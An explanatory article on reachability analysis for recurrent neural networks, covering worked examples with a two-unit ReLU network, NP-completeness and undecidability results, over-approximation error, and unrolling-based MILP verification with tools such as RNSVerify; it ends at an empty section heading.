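# Reachability analysis for recurrent neural networks: which methods exist and why they are hard to compare

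## What does it mean for a state of a recurrent network to be reachable?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each time step to the next. Earlier parts of the sequence can affect later outputs only through the hidden state, which serves as the network's memory. A feedforward network computes each output from the current input alone. Engineers use RNNs for tasks where outputs depend on earlier inputs, such as speech recognition, machine translation, trajectory prediction and the control of machines.

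Reachability analysis asks which states a system can get into from a given start. Programmers asked this about concurrent software before it was applied to neural networks, to make sure that two processes never both enter a piece of code meant for one at a time. In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) ask whether any input in a given set makes a feedforward network compute an output in a second given set. If the second set contains all the unwanted outputs and the answer is no, then every input in the first set is safe, including those nobody tested.

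Whether a recurrent network can reach a given state depends on where it starts, which inputs it receives and how many steps it takes, because it receives a new input and updates its state at every step. For a feedforward network, reachability involves only one input and one output. Papers on recurrent networks specify the starting state, inputs and number of steps differently, but use the same word, "reachable", for the results.

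### The recurrent update

At time step $t$ the network combines the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$ with the new input $x_t$:

$$h_t = f(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)$$

Here $W_h$ and $W_x$ are matrices of weights, $b$ is a vector of constants (the bias), and $f$ is the activation function, which acts on each component separately. Training fixes the weights, and the network then uses the same ones at every step. The initial state $h_0$ is usually the zero vector. A second formula, the output map, turns the hidden state into an output:

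$$y_t = g(W_y h_t + b_y)$$

with its own weights, bias and activation function $g$, which may simply leave its argument as it is. The components of the hidden state also go by the name of memory units. Networks with several recurrent layers repeat the update in each layer, with the hidden state of the layer below in place of $x_t$, and "the hidden state" then means the vectors of all layers together.

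The rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, is the most important activation function for verification. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Because it is linear on each side of zero, a ReLU network run for a fixed number of steps computes a piecewise linear function, and exact methods can work through the pieces.

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) gives about the smallest possible example, a network with one memory unit, ReLU activation and every weight equal to 1. The unit keeps a running sum that cannot fall below zero, so on the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 it takes the values 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. After the fourth input it is back at its starting value, and the network responds to later inputs as if it had not received the first four.

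Long short-term memory (LSTM) cells, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, carry a second vector besides the hidden state. They also have gates, which are factors between 0 and 1 that depend on the current input and the previous hidden state. The gates set how much old content to keep, how much new content to write and how much to pass on. Gated recurrent units (GRUs), which Cho and colleagues described in 2014, work similarly but have fewer gates and no second vector.

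In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) recommends viewing a recurrent network as an automaton, a machine that moves from state to state as it reads symbols. The hidden vectors are the states, the inputs are the symbols, and the update formula is the transition rule. We can then ask which states the network can reach, as we would for a program. But a vector of real numbers has infinitely many possible values, so the analysis has to handle whole sets of states at once instead of checking them one by one.

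### Sets of states and what a verifier can conclude

Fix a starting set $\mathcal{H}_0$ of hidden states, often just the zero vector, and for every step an input set $\mathcal{X}_t$ of admissible inputs. The reachable set at step $t$, or forward reachable set, is then

$$\mathcal{H}_t = \{\, f(W_h h + W_x x + b) \;:\; h \in \mathcal{H}_{t-1},\ x \in \mathcal{X}_t \,\}$$

A state is reachable at step $t$ if it belongs to this set, that is, if some starting state and some admissible sequence of inputs lead to it. The formula applies when the input at each step can be anything in its set, whatever the earlier inputs were. If inputs depend on earlier ones, one has to follow whole trajectories instead.

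The backward reachable set of a target set contains all starting states from which the network can enter the target in a given number of steps. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, use both forward and backward reachable sets for the same safety check. The unsafe set contains the states that must never occur, and the horizon $T$ is the number of steps over which the check runs. The system is safe up to $T$ if no forward reachable set meets the unsafe set, or equivalently, if no backward reachable set of the unsafe set meets the starting set. Zhang and Xu prefer the forward direction for proving safety, since the starting set is usually small compared with the space of all states. The backward direction is worth computing when the check fails, because it identifies exactly the starting states from which the network can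 enter the unsafe set.

Exact reachable sets soon become complicated, so many methods compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the reachable set and possibly also states that cannot occur. If the over-approximation does not overlap the unsafe set, neither does the reachable set, and safety is proved. If they do overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that the network never enters. Jacoby and colleagues warn that an apparent violation found by their own method may rest on memory values that the network cannot have at that time.

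A verifier is a program that takes a network, its input sets and a property, and returns "proved", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "proved" for a false property, and complete if it always ends with "proved" or "violated". A verifier that only over-approximates can be sound, but it will sometimes return "unknown". In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) claim soundness and completeness for the version of their method that computes exact sets, but only soundness for the faster version that relaxes them.

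These claims about algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Lomuscio and Maganti point out that rounding alone can make an unwanted output look unreachable. They guard against this by allowing a small total error in the equations that link one layer to the next, at most 0.000001 for most of their problems and 0.0001 for those with binary inputs. If a verifier takes no such precaution, a result it reports as "proved" has a weaker guarantee than the theorem behind it.

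### Two memory units, worked by hand

A network with two memory units is small enough to do all of this on paper. Take ReLU activation, no bias, $h_0 = (0,0)$, and the weights

$$W_h = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Write $p$ and $q$ for the two memory units. The update then says

$$p_t = \max(2(p_{t-1} - q_{t-1}) + x_t,\ 0), \qquad q_t = \max(2(p_{t-1} - q_{t-1}) - x_t,\ 0)$$

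Both units receive twice the difference of the old values. The input raises $p$ and lowers $q$ by the same amount, or the reverse. The first input $x_1$ can be any number from −1 to 1, and all later inputs are 0.

At step 1 the old values are zero, so the state is $(\max(x_1, 0), \max(-x_1, 0))$. A positive input puts the state on the horizontal axis, and a negative one puts it on the vertical axis. At step 2 both units receive the same number, $2(p_1 - q_1)$, which equals $2x_1$. If $x_1$ is positive, the state becomes $(2x_1, 2x_1)$, and if it is negative, ReLU sets both units to zero. In both cases $p$ and $q$ are now equal, so their difference is zero and every later state is $(0,0)$.

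| Step | States the network can be in | Is (1,1) among them? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the point (0,0) | no |
| 1 | the segment from (0,0) to (1,0) and the segment from (0,0) to (0,1) | no |
| 2 | the segment from (0,0) to (2,2) | yes, when $x_1 = 0.5$ |
| 3 and every later step | the point (0,0) | no |

So the state (1,1) is reachable at step 2 and at no other step. Checking only the final state of a ten-step run would miss it.

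Working backward from (1,1) gives the same result. With input 0, the next state is (1,1) exactly when $2(p - q) = 1$, so the possible previous states are those on the line $p - q = 0.5$. Of the states possible at step 1, only (0.5, 0) lies on that line, and only the input $x_1 = 0.5$ produces it.

Over-approximation can include unreachable states of this network as early as step 1. Suppose a verifier records only the range of each memory unit. Each unit can take any value from 0 to 1 at step 1, so the ranges together describe a full square with (1,1) as a corner. The true set is only two edges of that square, because at most one of the two units is positive at step 1. The verifier therefore has to return "unknown" when asked to show that the network avoids (1,1) at step 1, although the property is true. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks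 for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call states like (1,1) spurious, since their memory values can each occur but not together.

### Four choices behind the word

The horizon may be fixed or unbounded, meaning that it covers every step. Jacoby and colleagues limit the number of steps in each query. For their one-unit network, they allow inputs between −3 and 3 over five steps and ask whether the output can ever reach 16. It cannot, since the running sum grows by at most 3 a step and is therefore at most 15 after five. With a sixth step it can, because six inputs of 3 make 18. A proof for one horizon therefore doesn't show that the same claim holds for a longer one. For the two-unit network, it is easy to prove the unbounded claim that $p$ never exceeds 2, because the state is zero from step 3 on. Trained networks seldom settle like this, and Bollig proves that no algorithm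 can decide in general whether some input sequence, of any length, drives a ReLU network's output past a given threshold.

Reachability also depends on whether the target is an output or a hidden state. Tran and colleagues define reachability as computing the sets of possible outputs, and they use the hidden-state sets to compute them. The two kinds of set can differ greatly. If the two-unit network has the output $y_t = p_t - q_t$, then at step 2 the hidden state can be anywhere on a segment, but the output is always 0, so an engineer can't use it to tell where on the segment the hidden state is.

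Some reachability questions are about the network's memory. Marzari and Marchesini train an agent to cross a grid with obstacles while it observes only the neighbouring cells, so it relies on its hidden state for the rest. They fix the agent's current observation and ask whether any past could have left it with a hidden state that makes it choose a bad move, such as a step into an obstacle. This reverses the usual arrangement, because the current input is known and the hidden state is unknown. They count only hidden states from feasible histories, meaning those that the agent can produce by acting in its environment. An alarm about any other hidden state doesn't help anyone decide whether to deploy the agent.

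Reachability also depends on where the inputs come from. They may come freely from outside, or the network may sit in a closed loop, in which its output influences its own later inputs. The two-unit network, with the same weights throughout, shows how much this and the choice of input sets matter. With later inputs equal to 0, as above, (1,1) is reachable at step 2 only. If every input can range freely from −1 to 1, (1,1) is reachable at every step from the second on, because any number of zeros can precede the inputs 0.5 and 0. In a closed loop where each output $y_t = p_t - q_t$ becomes the next input, a positive first input $x_1$ leads to $(3x_1, x_1)$ at step 2 and $(6x_1, 2x_1)$ at step 3, with both values doubling at each later step, while a negative one leads to (0,0). The first unit is therefore always three times the second from step 2 on, and (1,1) is never reachable.

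Closed loops arise naturally in control. Zhang and Xu study two carts with springs and dampers, and a controller that applies a force to each cart to bring it to rest. They train a recurrent network with four memory units to imitate the motion of the carts in steps of 0.1 seconds, train another with eight to imitate the controller, and connect the two. The state of interest is the positions and velocities of the two carts, which the combined network outputs and then takes as its next input. Zhang and Xu define a small unsafe region of positions and velocities. They then compute every starting state in a given set from which the system enters that region in five steps, along with the states it passes through on the way. An engineer can use these results to decide which starting states to forbid or where to improve the controller. However, the guarantee covers the two networks, and it extends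 to real carts only as far as the networks imitate them accurately, which the reachability computation does not check.

The last choice is how much of the input space to cover. A query may cover all admissible inputs, as in the cases so far, or only small changes to one given sequence. The network is locally robust at that sequence if no such change alters its answer. Tran and colleagues let an attacker shift every element of the sequence by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, which turns each input into a set of inputs, and ask whether any resulting output enters the unsafe region. Lomuscio and Maganti note that searching for adversarial inputs, which are slightly altered inputs that cause an error, is a special case of reachability where the input set surrounds one example.

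Speaker recognition, from which Jacoby and colleagues take their benchmarks, shows why this question matters for a network that classifies sequences. The network receives a recording piece by piece and has to name the person who is talking. If a telephone service used it to admit callers, an attacker who could change the result with a barely audible disturbance could get in. A proof of local robustness for a given recording guarantees that no disturbance up to size $\varepsilon$ changes the result.

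A proof that the network is robust around one recording does not cover other recordings. Suppose the two-unit network answers "yes" to a two-step sequence when $p_2$ is above 0.4, and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1. Around the sequence (0.5, 0), $p_2$ stays between 0.7 and 1.3, so the answer is always "yes". Around (0.25, 0), it ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, so the answer can change. Tran and colleagues deal with this by testing a collection of sequences and reporting the share for which they can prove robustness, so 20 out of 25 gives 0.8. That figure depends on the collection as well as the network and, if the verifier is incomplete, on how often it returns "unknown".

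Small numerical changes to the input do not make sense for every kind of sequence. Bollig gives the example of a classifier that reads an email word by word and returns the probability that it is spam. Each word is encoded as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A vector shifted by 0.1 no longer encodes any word, so a proof about the shifted vectors covers inputs that do not correspond to any message. It is more useful to ask about all sequences of words, but with no limit on the length of the message, this is the general problem that Bollig proves undecidable.

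The four choices differ across the works introduced here, so two verifiers can both return "proved" for the same network after proving quite different statements about it.

| Work | Horizon | Target | Source of the inputs | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacoby and colleagues, one-unit example | fixed bound | output | free | all inputs in a range |
| Tran and colleagues | fixed | output | free | small changes to one sequence |
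| Zhang and Xu | fixed | output, which is also the next input | closed loop | all starts in a set |
| Marzari and Marchesini | any feasible history up to the current observation | hidden state | closed loop with an environment | all feasible histories |
| Bollig, undecidability proof | unbounded | output | free | all sequences over a finite alphabet |

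## Why is reachability harder to decide with recurrence?

Methods for feedforward networks do not carry over directly to recurrent ones, for two reasons. First, an exact answer is always computable for a feedforward ReLU network, though it takes a lot of computation, while no algorithm can decide every reachability question for recurrent networks with no limit on the number of steps. Second, over-approximation avoids much of the computation but introduces errors, and recurrence carries the error of each step into the next.

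### What an exact answer costs for a feedforward network

In the paper that introduced the Reluplex verifier, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) claimed that reachability for feedforward ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

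The claim was right, but its proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used an input as the certificate, which is checked by running the network on it and seeing whether the output is in the target set. But inputs are real numbers, and they did not rule out that every suitable input has far too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list that records whether each ReLU is active (passes its input on) or inactive (returns zero). Once these choices are fixed, the whole network is linear, and linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether the resulting system of linear inequalities has a solution. It also follows that some suitable input is short enough to write down, because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution of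 polynomial length.

The other half of the proof shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of three variables or negated variables joined by "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses at once. A small network can evaluate such a formula if 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Negation is $1 - x$, and a clause is

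$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$$

which is 0 if all three values are 0, and 1 otherwise. The network adds up the clause values. With three clauses, the output 3 is reachable exactly when the formula has a solution.

This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1, and a network also accepts 0.5. Katz and colleagues therefore added the expression $\max(0, \varepsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \varepsilon)$ for each input and required it to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$. They claimed that this leaves only inputs within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1. In fact it excludes nothing between 0 and 1, as Sälzer and Lange show. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $x = 0.5$, for example, both terms are zero and the input passes. Their replacement is

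$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12$$

which is zero only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues also fixed this half of the proof in a later version, but not the half about certificates.

The problem stays NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The same is true if all weights and biases are limited to one negative value, one positive value and zero. Sälzer and Lange identify the number of ReLUs as the source of the difficulty. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so $n$ ReLUs have $2^n$ combinations. If $n$ stays below a fixed limit, a verifier can try them all in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues saw this exponential growth in practice with general-purpose solvers, which could handle only very small networks. NP-completeness describes the worst case, so it doesn't rule out useful verifiers.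 Reluplex, for example, splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to, and it proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each.

All of this applies to a recurrent network with a fixed horizon. After one step from the zero state, a recurrent network is equivalent to a feedforward network with one hidden layer, so the problem is already NP-hard at $T = 1$. For longer horizons, the certificate needs one entry per memory unit and step, so eight memory units over 100 steps require 800 entries. The problem remains in NP if its size includes all $T$ steps. Reachability over a fixed horizon is therefore in the same complexity class as reachability for a deep feedforward network, but a small recurrent network can require as many case distinctions as a large feedforward one.

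### Why no algorithm covers every horizon

Sälzer and Lange observe that reachability in ordinary programs concerns how many steps lead from one state to another. In a feedforward network, the number of layers fixes the number of steps, and the difficulty comes from the continuous range of values. A recurrent network without a horizon has both an unbounded number of steps and a continuous range of values.

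Siegelmann and Sontag proved that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Unbounded reachability, the question of whether a network ever enters a given set of hidden states, is therefore undecidable. If a verifier could always answer it, we could translate any program into a network, choose the hidden states that represent "halted" as the target, and learn whether the program ever halts. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

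It may seem odd that a fixed number of memory units can replace unlimited memory. They can because a real number has unlimited digits. Take a memory unit that starts at 0 and receives one bit $u_t$ per step:

$$p_t = \tfrac12 (p_{t-1} + u_t)$$

On the bits 1, 0, 1 it takes the values 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625. In binary these are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.101, so the digits after the point are the bits received so far, latest first.

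Bollig's own undecidability proof, for networks with ReLU memory units, uses numbers of this form to encode Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. An instance of that problem consists of two tables that each translate the letters of an alphabet into blocks of bits. The question is whether some word has the same translation under both tables. As the network reads a word, it builds up one number for each translation, $a$ and $b$. Every block begins with a 1, so different translations give different numbers. The value $r = (a + 1 - b)/2$ is then exactly ½ only when the translations agree. Since $r(1-r)$ reaches its maximum of ¼ only at $r = ½$, the network can detect agreement by checking whether $r(1-r)$ is at least ¼. Bollig constructs the network from an automaton that changes state at random, and the network's memory units hold the probabilities of the automaton's states. A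 verifier that could decide whether some word takes the output to the threshold would therefore solve Post's problem.

A verifier for ReLU networks can confirm that a target is reachable whenever it is, but no verifier can prove safety in every case where it holds. Reachability at any fixed horizon is decidable for these networks, so the verifier can check horizon 1, then 2, then 3 and so on. This search eventually finds the target if it is reachable, but otherwise never ends. Many individual networks are still easy to verify, such as the two-unit network.

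Reachability can be undecidable even without recurrent weights. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, study feedforward networks that control physical systems. They point out that reachability is undecidable even when explicit rules control the system, because such systems can simulate two-counter machines, for which reachability is undecidable. When a feedforward network controls a vehicle in a closed loop, the vehicle's position and velocity can serve as the memory that the network lacks.

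### How much depends on exact arithmetic

The undecidability result depends on the activation function. Bollig contrasts ReLU with the Heaviside function, which returns only 0 or 1. A network with $n$ Heaviside memory units has at most $2^n$ hidden states after the first step, so a verifier can check them all, which makes reachability decidable.

Part of the theory is unsettled for smooth activation functions even without recurrence. Bollig considers a logical language for properties of feedforward networks that use ReLU, a logarithmic variant of it, and the S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh. Deciding every statement in this language is equivalent to deciding every statement about real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function, a problem that Tarski posed and that is still open. The language can express much more than reachability, so reachability for these networks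 might be decidable even if the full language is not.

The other assumption is exact arithmetic. The memory unit that stores bits needs one more binary digit at every step, but a standard 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 significant binary digits. After about two dozen bits, rounding starts to destroy the oldest ones. A network on a real computer has finitely many hidden states, at most $2^{32n}$ for $n$ memory units of 32 bits each, so a search that records every state it has visited must end, even with no limit on the horizon. The theorem therefore does not apply to such networks, and their unbounded reachability is decidable in principle.

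In practice this helps very little. Four memory units already allow about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ states, and checking a billion billion of them per second would take around ten trillion years. The result would also hold only for one exact way of rounding, and the same network can round differently on other hardware, for instance if that hardware adds the terms of a sum in a different order. Verifiers therefore still usually work with sets of real-valued states.

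### How the error of an over-approximation builds up

The simplest way to reason about many states at once is interval arithmetic, which keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. The rules are

$$[a,b] + [c,d] = [a+c,\ b+d], \qquad [a,b] - [c,d] = [a-d,\ b-c]$$

Multiplying by a positive number scales both bounds, multiplying by a negative number also swaps them, and ReLU replaces any negative bound with zero. The resulting bounds contain every possible value, so a verifier that uses these rules is sound.

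When the same two-unit network receives a first input between −1 and 1 and zeros afterwards, both units lie in $[0,1]$ at step 1. At step 2 each unit receives $2(p_1 - q_1)$, which interval arithmetic places in $[-2,2]$, and ReLU turns this into $[0,2]$. The same calculation gives $[0,4]$ at step 3 and $[0,8]$ at step 4. The upper bound doubles at every step, although the state is exactly zero from step 3 on.

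The last column of the table shows the result of one step of interval arithmetic, starting from the exact range of each unit at the previous step. This separates the error introduced in that step from the error inherited from earlier steps.

| Step | Exact range of each unit | Interval arithmetic throughout | One interval step from the exact ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
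| 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 to 8 | 0 |

At step 2 the range of each unit is still exact. As at step 1, the intervals do not capture the relation between the units, which are now always equal. They therefore also allow $p = 2$ together with $q = 0$, and this pair produces the 4 at step 3. By contrast, the error at step 4 comes entirely from the error at step 3. A verifier that started from the correct state at step 3 would get exactly zero, but one that starts from $[0,4]$ doubles the existing error.

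Errors do not always grow. Let $w_t$ be the width of the widest interval at step $t$, let $s$ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of $W_h$, and let $r$ be the most that a new input can add to the width. Then

$$w_t \le s\, w_{t-1} + r$$

If $s$ is below 1 and the network starts from a single state, the width never exceeds $r/(1-s)$. In the two-unit network, $s$ is 4. If every 2 in $W_h$ were 0.2, $s$ would be 0.4 and the upper bounds would shrink from 1 to 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008. Large recurrent weights are therefore a problem for interval arithmetic even when their effects cancel in the network itself, as they do here.

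Many verifiers use linear bounds, which enclose each activation function between two straight lines. Each bound is then a formula in earlier values, which preserves some of the relations between units. Lin and Hong (2026) explain where these bounds lose precision in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*. If the input of a ReLU cannot change sign, the lines match the function exactly. If the input ranges from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, the ReLU is unstable, and the two lines lie $-lu/(u-l)$ apart. The recurrent connections feed this gap back into the network. On the two-unit network, these lines give an upper bound of 3 at step 2, worse than the 2 from interval arithmetic. But the bound then stays at 3 instead of doubling, because the terms that contain the old state cancel. It never falls to the correct value of zero, because the gap between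 the lines adds new error at every step.

Early errors do the most harm because they pass through more steps before reaching the output. Lin and Hong illustrate this with an invented example of a classifier with one unstable ReLU at step 1 and another at step 2. The lower bound on the correct answer's score is 0.18 and the upper bound on the best rival's is 0.21, so the verifier cannot prove robustness. It then handles negative and positive inputs to the step-1 ReLU as separate cases, which makes that unit exact. The bounds become 0.23 and 0.19 in one case and 0.27 and 0.17 in the other, which proves robustness without a split at step 2. But each further split can double the number of cases, so removing all the error this way takes exponential time, as computing an exact answer does.

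Feedback from outside the network has the same effect. Tian and colleagues ran Polar, an existing reachability tool, on a moving agent with a feedforward controller, which has no memory of its own. Polar approximates the controller by a polynomial plus an error margin. That margin grew from ±0.98 at the third time step to ±4.47 at the fourth, while the margin for the agent's motion grew only from ±0.17 to ±0.46. Most of the overestimate therefore came from approximating the controller. Tian and colleagues instead train the controller to choose the same action for all states within a small box. The verifier can then look up the action for each box and only has to approximate the motion.

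A four-layer feedforward network with the weights of the two-unit example would give the same bounds of 1, 2, 4 and 8, so lost relations and inherited error are problems for deep networks in general. But a feedforward network has a fixed number of layers, eight in the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified, and receives input only at the first layer. A recurrent network applies the same weights for as long as it runs, and each new input can add uncertainty. A controller that updates every 0.1 seconds, like the one for the two carts, makes 600 updates in a minute. If an upper bound started at 1 and doubled with each later update, it would exceed $10^{180}$ by the end of that minute.

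## Can the network be unrolled and checked as a feedforward one?

A recurrent network can be unrolled and checked as a feedforward one for a fixed number of time steps. Unrolling copies the network once per time step and stacks the copies as layers of a feedforward network. The copies share the same weights, and each passes its hidden state to the next. A feedforward verifier can then check the stack exactly, without the errors that an over-approximation carries from step to step. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) implemented this method in a program called RNSVerify, described in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*. At the time they knew of no other method for verifying recurrent networks. SAIL, a research group at Imperial College London, distributes RNSVerify as an extension of NSVerify, which does the same job for agents with feedforward networks.

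### The agent and its environment

RNSVerify checks closed loops between an agent and its environment. The environment has a state, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and an observation function determines how much of that state the agent receives. The agent is a recurrent network with ReLU units that takes all observations so far as input and returns an action. A transition function then computes the next state from the current state and the action. The observation function, the transition function and the set of initial states must all be expressible as linear constraints, so an environment with curved functions first needs a piecewise linear approximation, and any proof then applies to that approximation.

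A user can ask whether a condition holds after exactly $k$ steps from every initial state, such as whether a cart is at most 10 units from the start of its track after five steps. The user can also ask whether one condition becomes true within $k$ steps while another holds until then.

### Two ways to store the later inputs

A recurrent network receives its inputs one at a time, but a feedforward network receives them all at the first layer, so the unrolled network has to carry information about later inputs through its earlier layers. Akintunde and colleagues give two constructions. "Input on Demand" passes each input along unchanged to the layer where it is used and multiplies it by $W_x$ there. "Input on Start" multiplies all inputs by $W_x$ in the first layer and carries the products forward.

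When the two-unit network from the earlier examples is unrolled over two steps with Input on Demand, the first layer computes $p_1$ and $q_1$ from $x_1$ and passes on three numbers, $p_1$, $q_1$ and $x_2$. The second layer computes $p_2$ and $q_2$ from them. With Input on Start, the first layer passes on four numbers, because it has already turned $x_2$ into the pair $x_2$ and $-x_2$.

Akintunde and colleagues prove that both constructions return the same output as the recurrent network on every input sequence of the chosen length. They show layer by layer that layer $t$ contains the hidden state $h_t$. Their definitions list only the weights of each layer, but the equivalence also requires the waiting numbers to bypass the ReLU. Otherwise, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, Input on Start would turn the waiting −0.5 into 0, and $q_2$ would be 2 instead of 1.5.

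The constructions differ in size. If the network has $n$ memory units and each input consists of $m$ numbers, a waiting input takes up $m$ places with Input on Demand and $n$ places with Input on Start. For 16 memory units, two numbers per input and eight steps, the first layer passes on 30 numbers with Input on Demand and 128 with Input on Start. Input on Start is smaller only when $m$ is greater than $n$, as with words encoded as vectors of 10,000 entries.

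### One ReLU as four inequalities

The sums in the unrolled network are linear, but every ReLU requires a case distinction. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) can handle both. A MILP solver looks for values that satisfy linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. RNSVerify uses a commercial solver, Gurobi.

Lomuscio and Maganti had already worked out such an encoding for feedforward networks, with a single binary variable per ReLU. Let $z$ be the input of the ReLU and $y$ its output, let $\delta$ be either 0 or 1, and let $M$ be a large constant. The constraints are

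$$y \ge z, \qquad y \le z + M\delta, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y \le M(1-\delta)$$

If $\delta = 0$, the first two inequalities force $y = z$, and the third then requires $z \ge 0$. If $\delta = 1$, the last two force $y = 0$, and the first then requires $z \le 0$. For example, with $z = -3$ and $M = 10$, setting $\delta = 0$ would require $y$ to be at most −3 and at least 0, which is impossible, so the solver must set $\delta = 1$ and $y = 0$.

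$M$ must be at least $|z|$ for every value $z$ can take. With $M = 10$ and $z = 20$, no choice of $y$ and $\delta$ satisfies all four inequalities. The solver would then rule out a state that the network can reach, and the verifier could report a false property as proved. Recurrence makes it harder to keep a safe $M$ small. If the limits on $z$ come from interval arithmetic, as in the two-unit network, $M$ may have to double at every step.

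To check a property, the verifier adds constraints for the initial states and for the property's negation. Any solution is a counterexample that includes the states and actions leading to the violation. If there is no solution, the property holds.

Each memory unit needs one binary variable per step. A network with $n$ memory units over $T$ steps therefore needs $nT$ binary variables, another $nT$ variables for the hidden states, and $4nT$ inequalities, not counting the inputs and the environment. For example, 16 units over eight steps need 128 binary variables and 512 inequalities, while 64 units over 100 steps need 6,400 binary variables. In the worst case the solver has to check $2^{nT}$ combinations, although it can usually discard large groups of them at once.

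### What RNSVerify could solve

Akintunde and colleagues tested RNSVerify on a network trained to keep a pendulum upright with small pushes to either side. The network had 16 memory units and received the pendulum's angle and angular velocity at every step. At the start, the pendulum was upright or leaned up to 2.8 degrees to the right, and it was either at rest or moving further right. RNSVerify had to determine whether the pendulum could be more than a given angle to the left of vertical after a given number of steps. They tried four limits on the angle, between 2.6 and 18 degrees, and one to eight steps, on a computer with 4 GB of memory. The times below are for the slowest of the four limits.

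| Steps | Variables, Input on Start | Variables, Input on Demand | Slowest check, Input on Start | Slowest check, Input on Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 736 | 620 | 0.2 s | 0.3 s |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 | 7.2 s | 5.4 s |
| 6 | 5,788 | 3,008 | 74.0 s | 14.0 s |
| 7 | 8,171 | 3,915 | 207.8 s | 31.9 s |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 | 693.2 s | 0.7 s |

With the limit at 2.6 degrees, RNSVerify found a violation after three steps. The pendulum started upright and at rest, and the agent pushed it left three times instead of correcting the fall. Akintunde and colleagues suggest retraining the agent after such a result and verifying it again.

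The paper claims that Input on Demand was faster in all cases, but its measurements include five small exceptions, all at two or three steps. From four steps on, Input on Demand was faster for every limit. The sharp drop in solving time between seven and eight steps probably comes from a change in the answer, since a solver can stop at the first counterexample, while a proof has to rule out every case.

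The variable counts are much higher than $nT$ would suggest because every action depends on all observations so far, and RNSVerify adds a complete new unrolling for each action. Eight steps require unrollings of lengths one to eight, which together contain 36 copies of the memory units, although eight would be enough. The waiting inputs add more variables. For both constructions, the published counts grow exactly as a cubic polynomial in the number of steps.

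Unrolling gives exact answers and concrete counterexamples, and any improvement in feedforward verifiers benefits recurrent networks too. Akintunde and colleagues point out that other kinds of solver could replace MILP. But the equivalence holds only for sequences of the chosen length, so a proof for eight steps does not cover a ninth. Although they describe RNSVerify as scaling well with the number of steps, eight steps with 16 memory units is a small test. On a later task with 64 memory units, it ran out of time from the sixth step on.

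### Describing each step by the one before

*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) removes the repeated unrollings. Its constraints define the hidden state at each step from the previous hidden state and the new input, then reuse it for the next action. The encoding therefore needs only one copy of the network per step, and each further step adds the same number of variables. The method also covers networks with several recurrent layers, and environments where the same action can have more than one outcome, for instance because of wind.

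They also propose a check with no limit on the number of steps, for properties of the form "condition $C$ always holds". The algorithm collects every action the agent could take after any history in which $C$ held, then checks whether any of these actions could lead from a state where $C$ holds to one where it doesn't. If none can, $C$ holds forever. The check is sound but not complete. When it fails, their pseudocode returns "False", but this result means "unknown", because the agent may never take that action in a state where it would violate $C$.

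The paper is a three-page extended abstract without experiments, so it provides no evidence of how much faster the new encoding is. In an interview with SAIL (2023), Hosseini gave a moon rover as a typical application, because it must remember past actions and observations in unfamiliar terrain. He added that verification methods did not yet scale to systems that complex.

### Temporal logic and several agents

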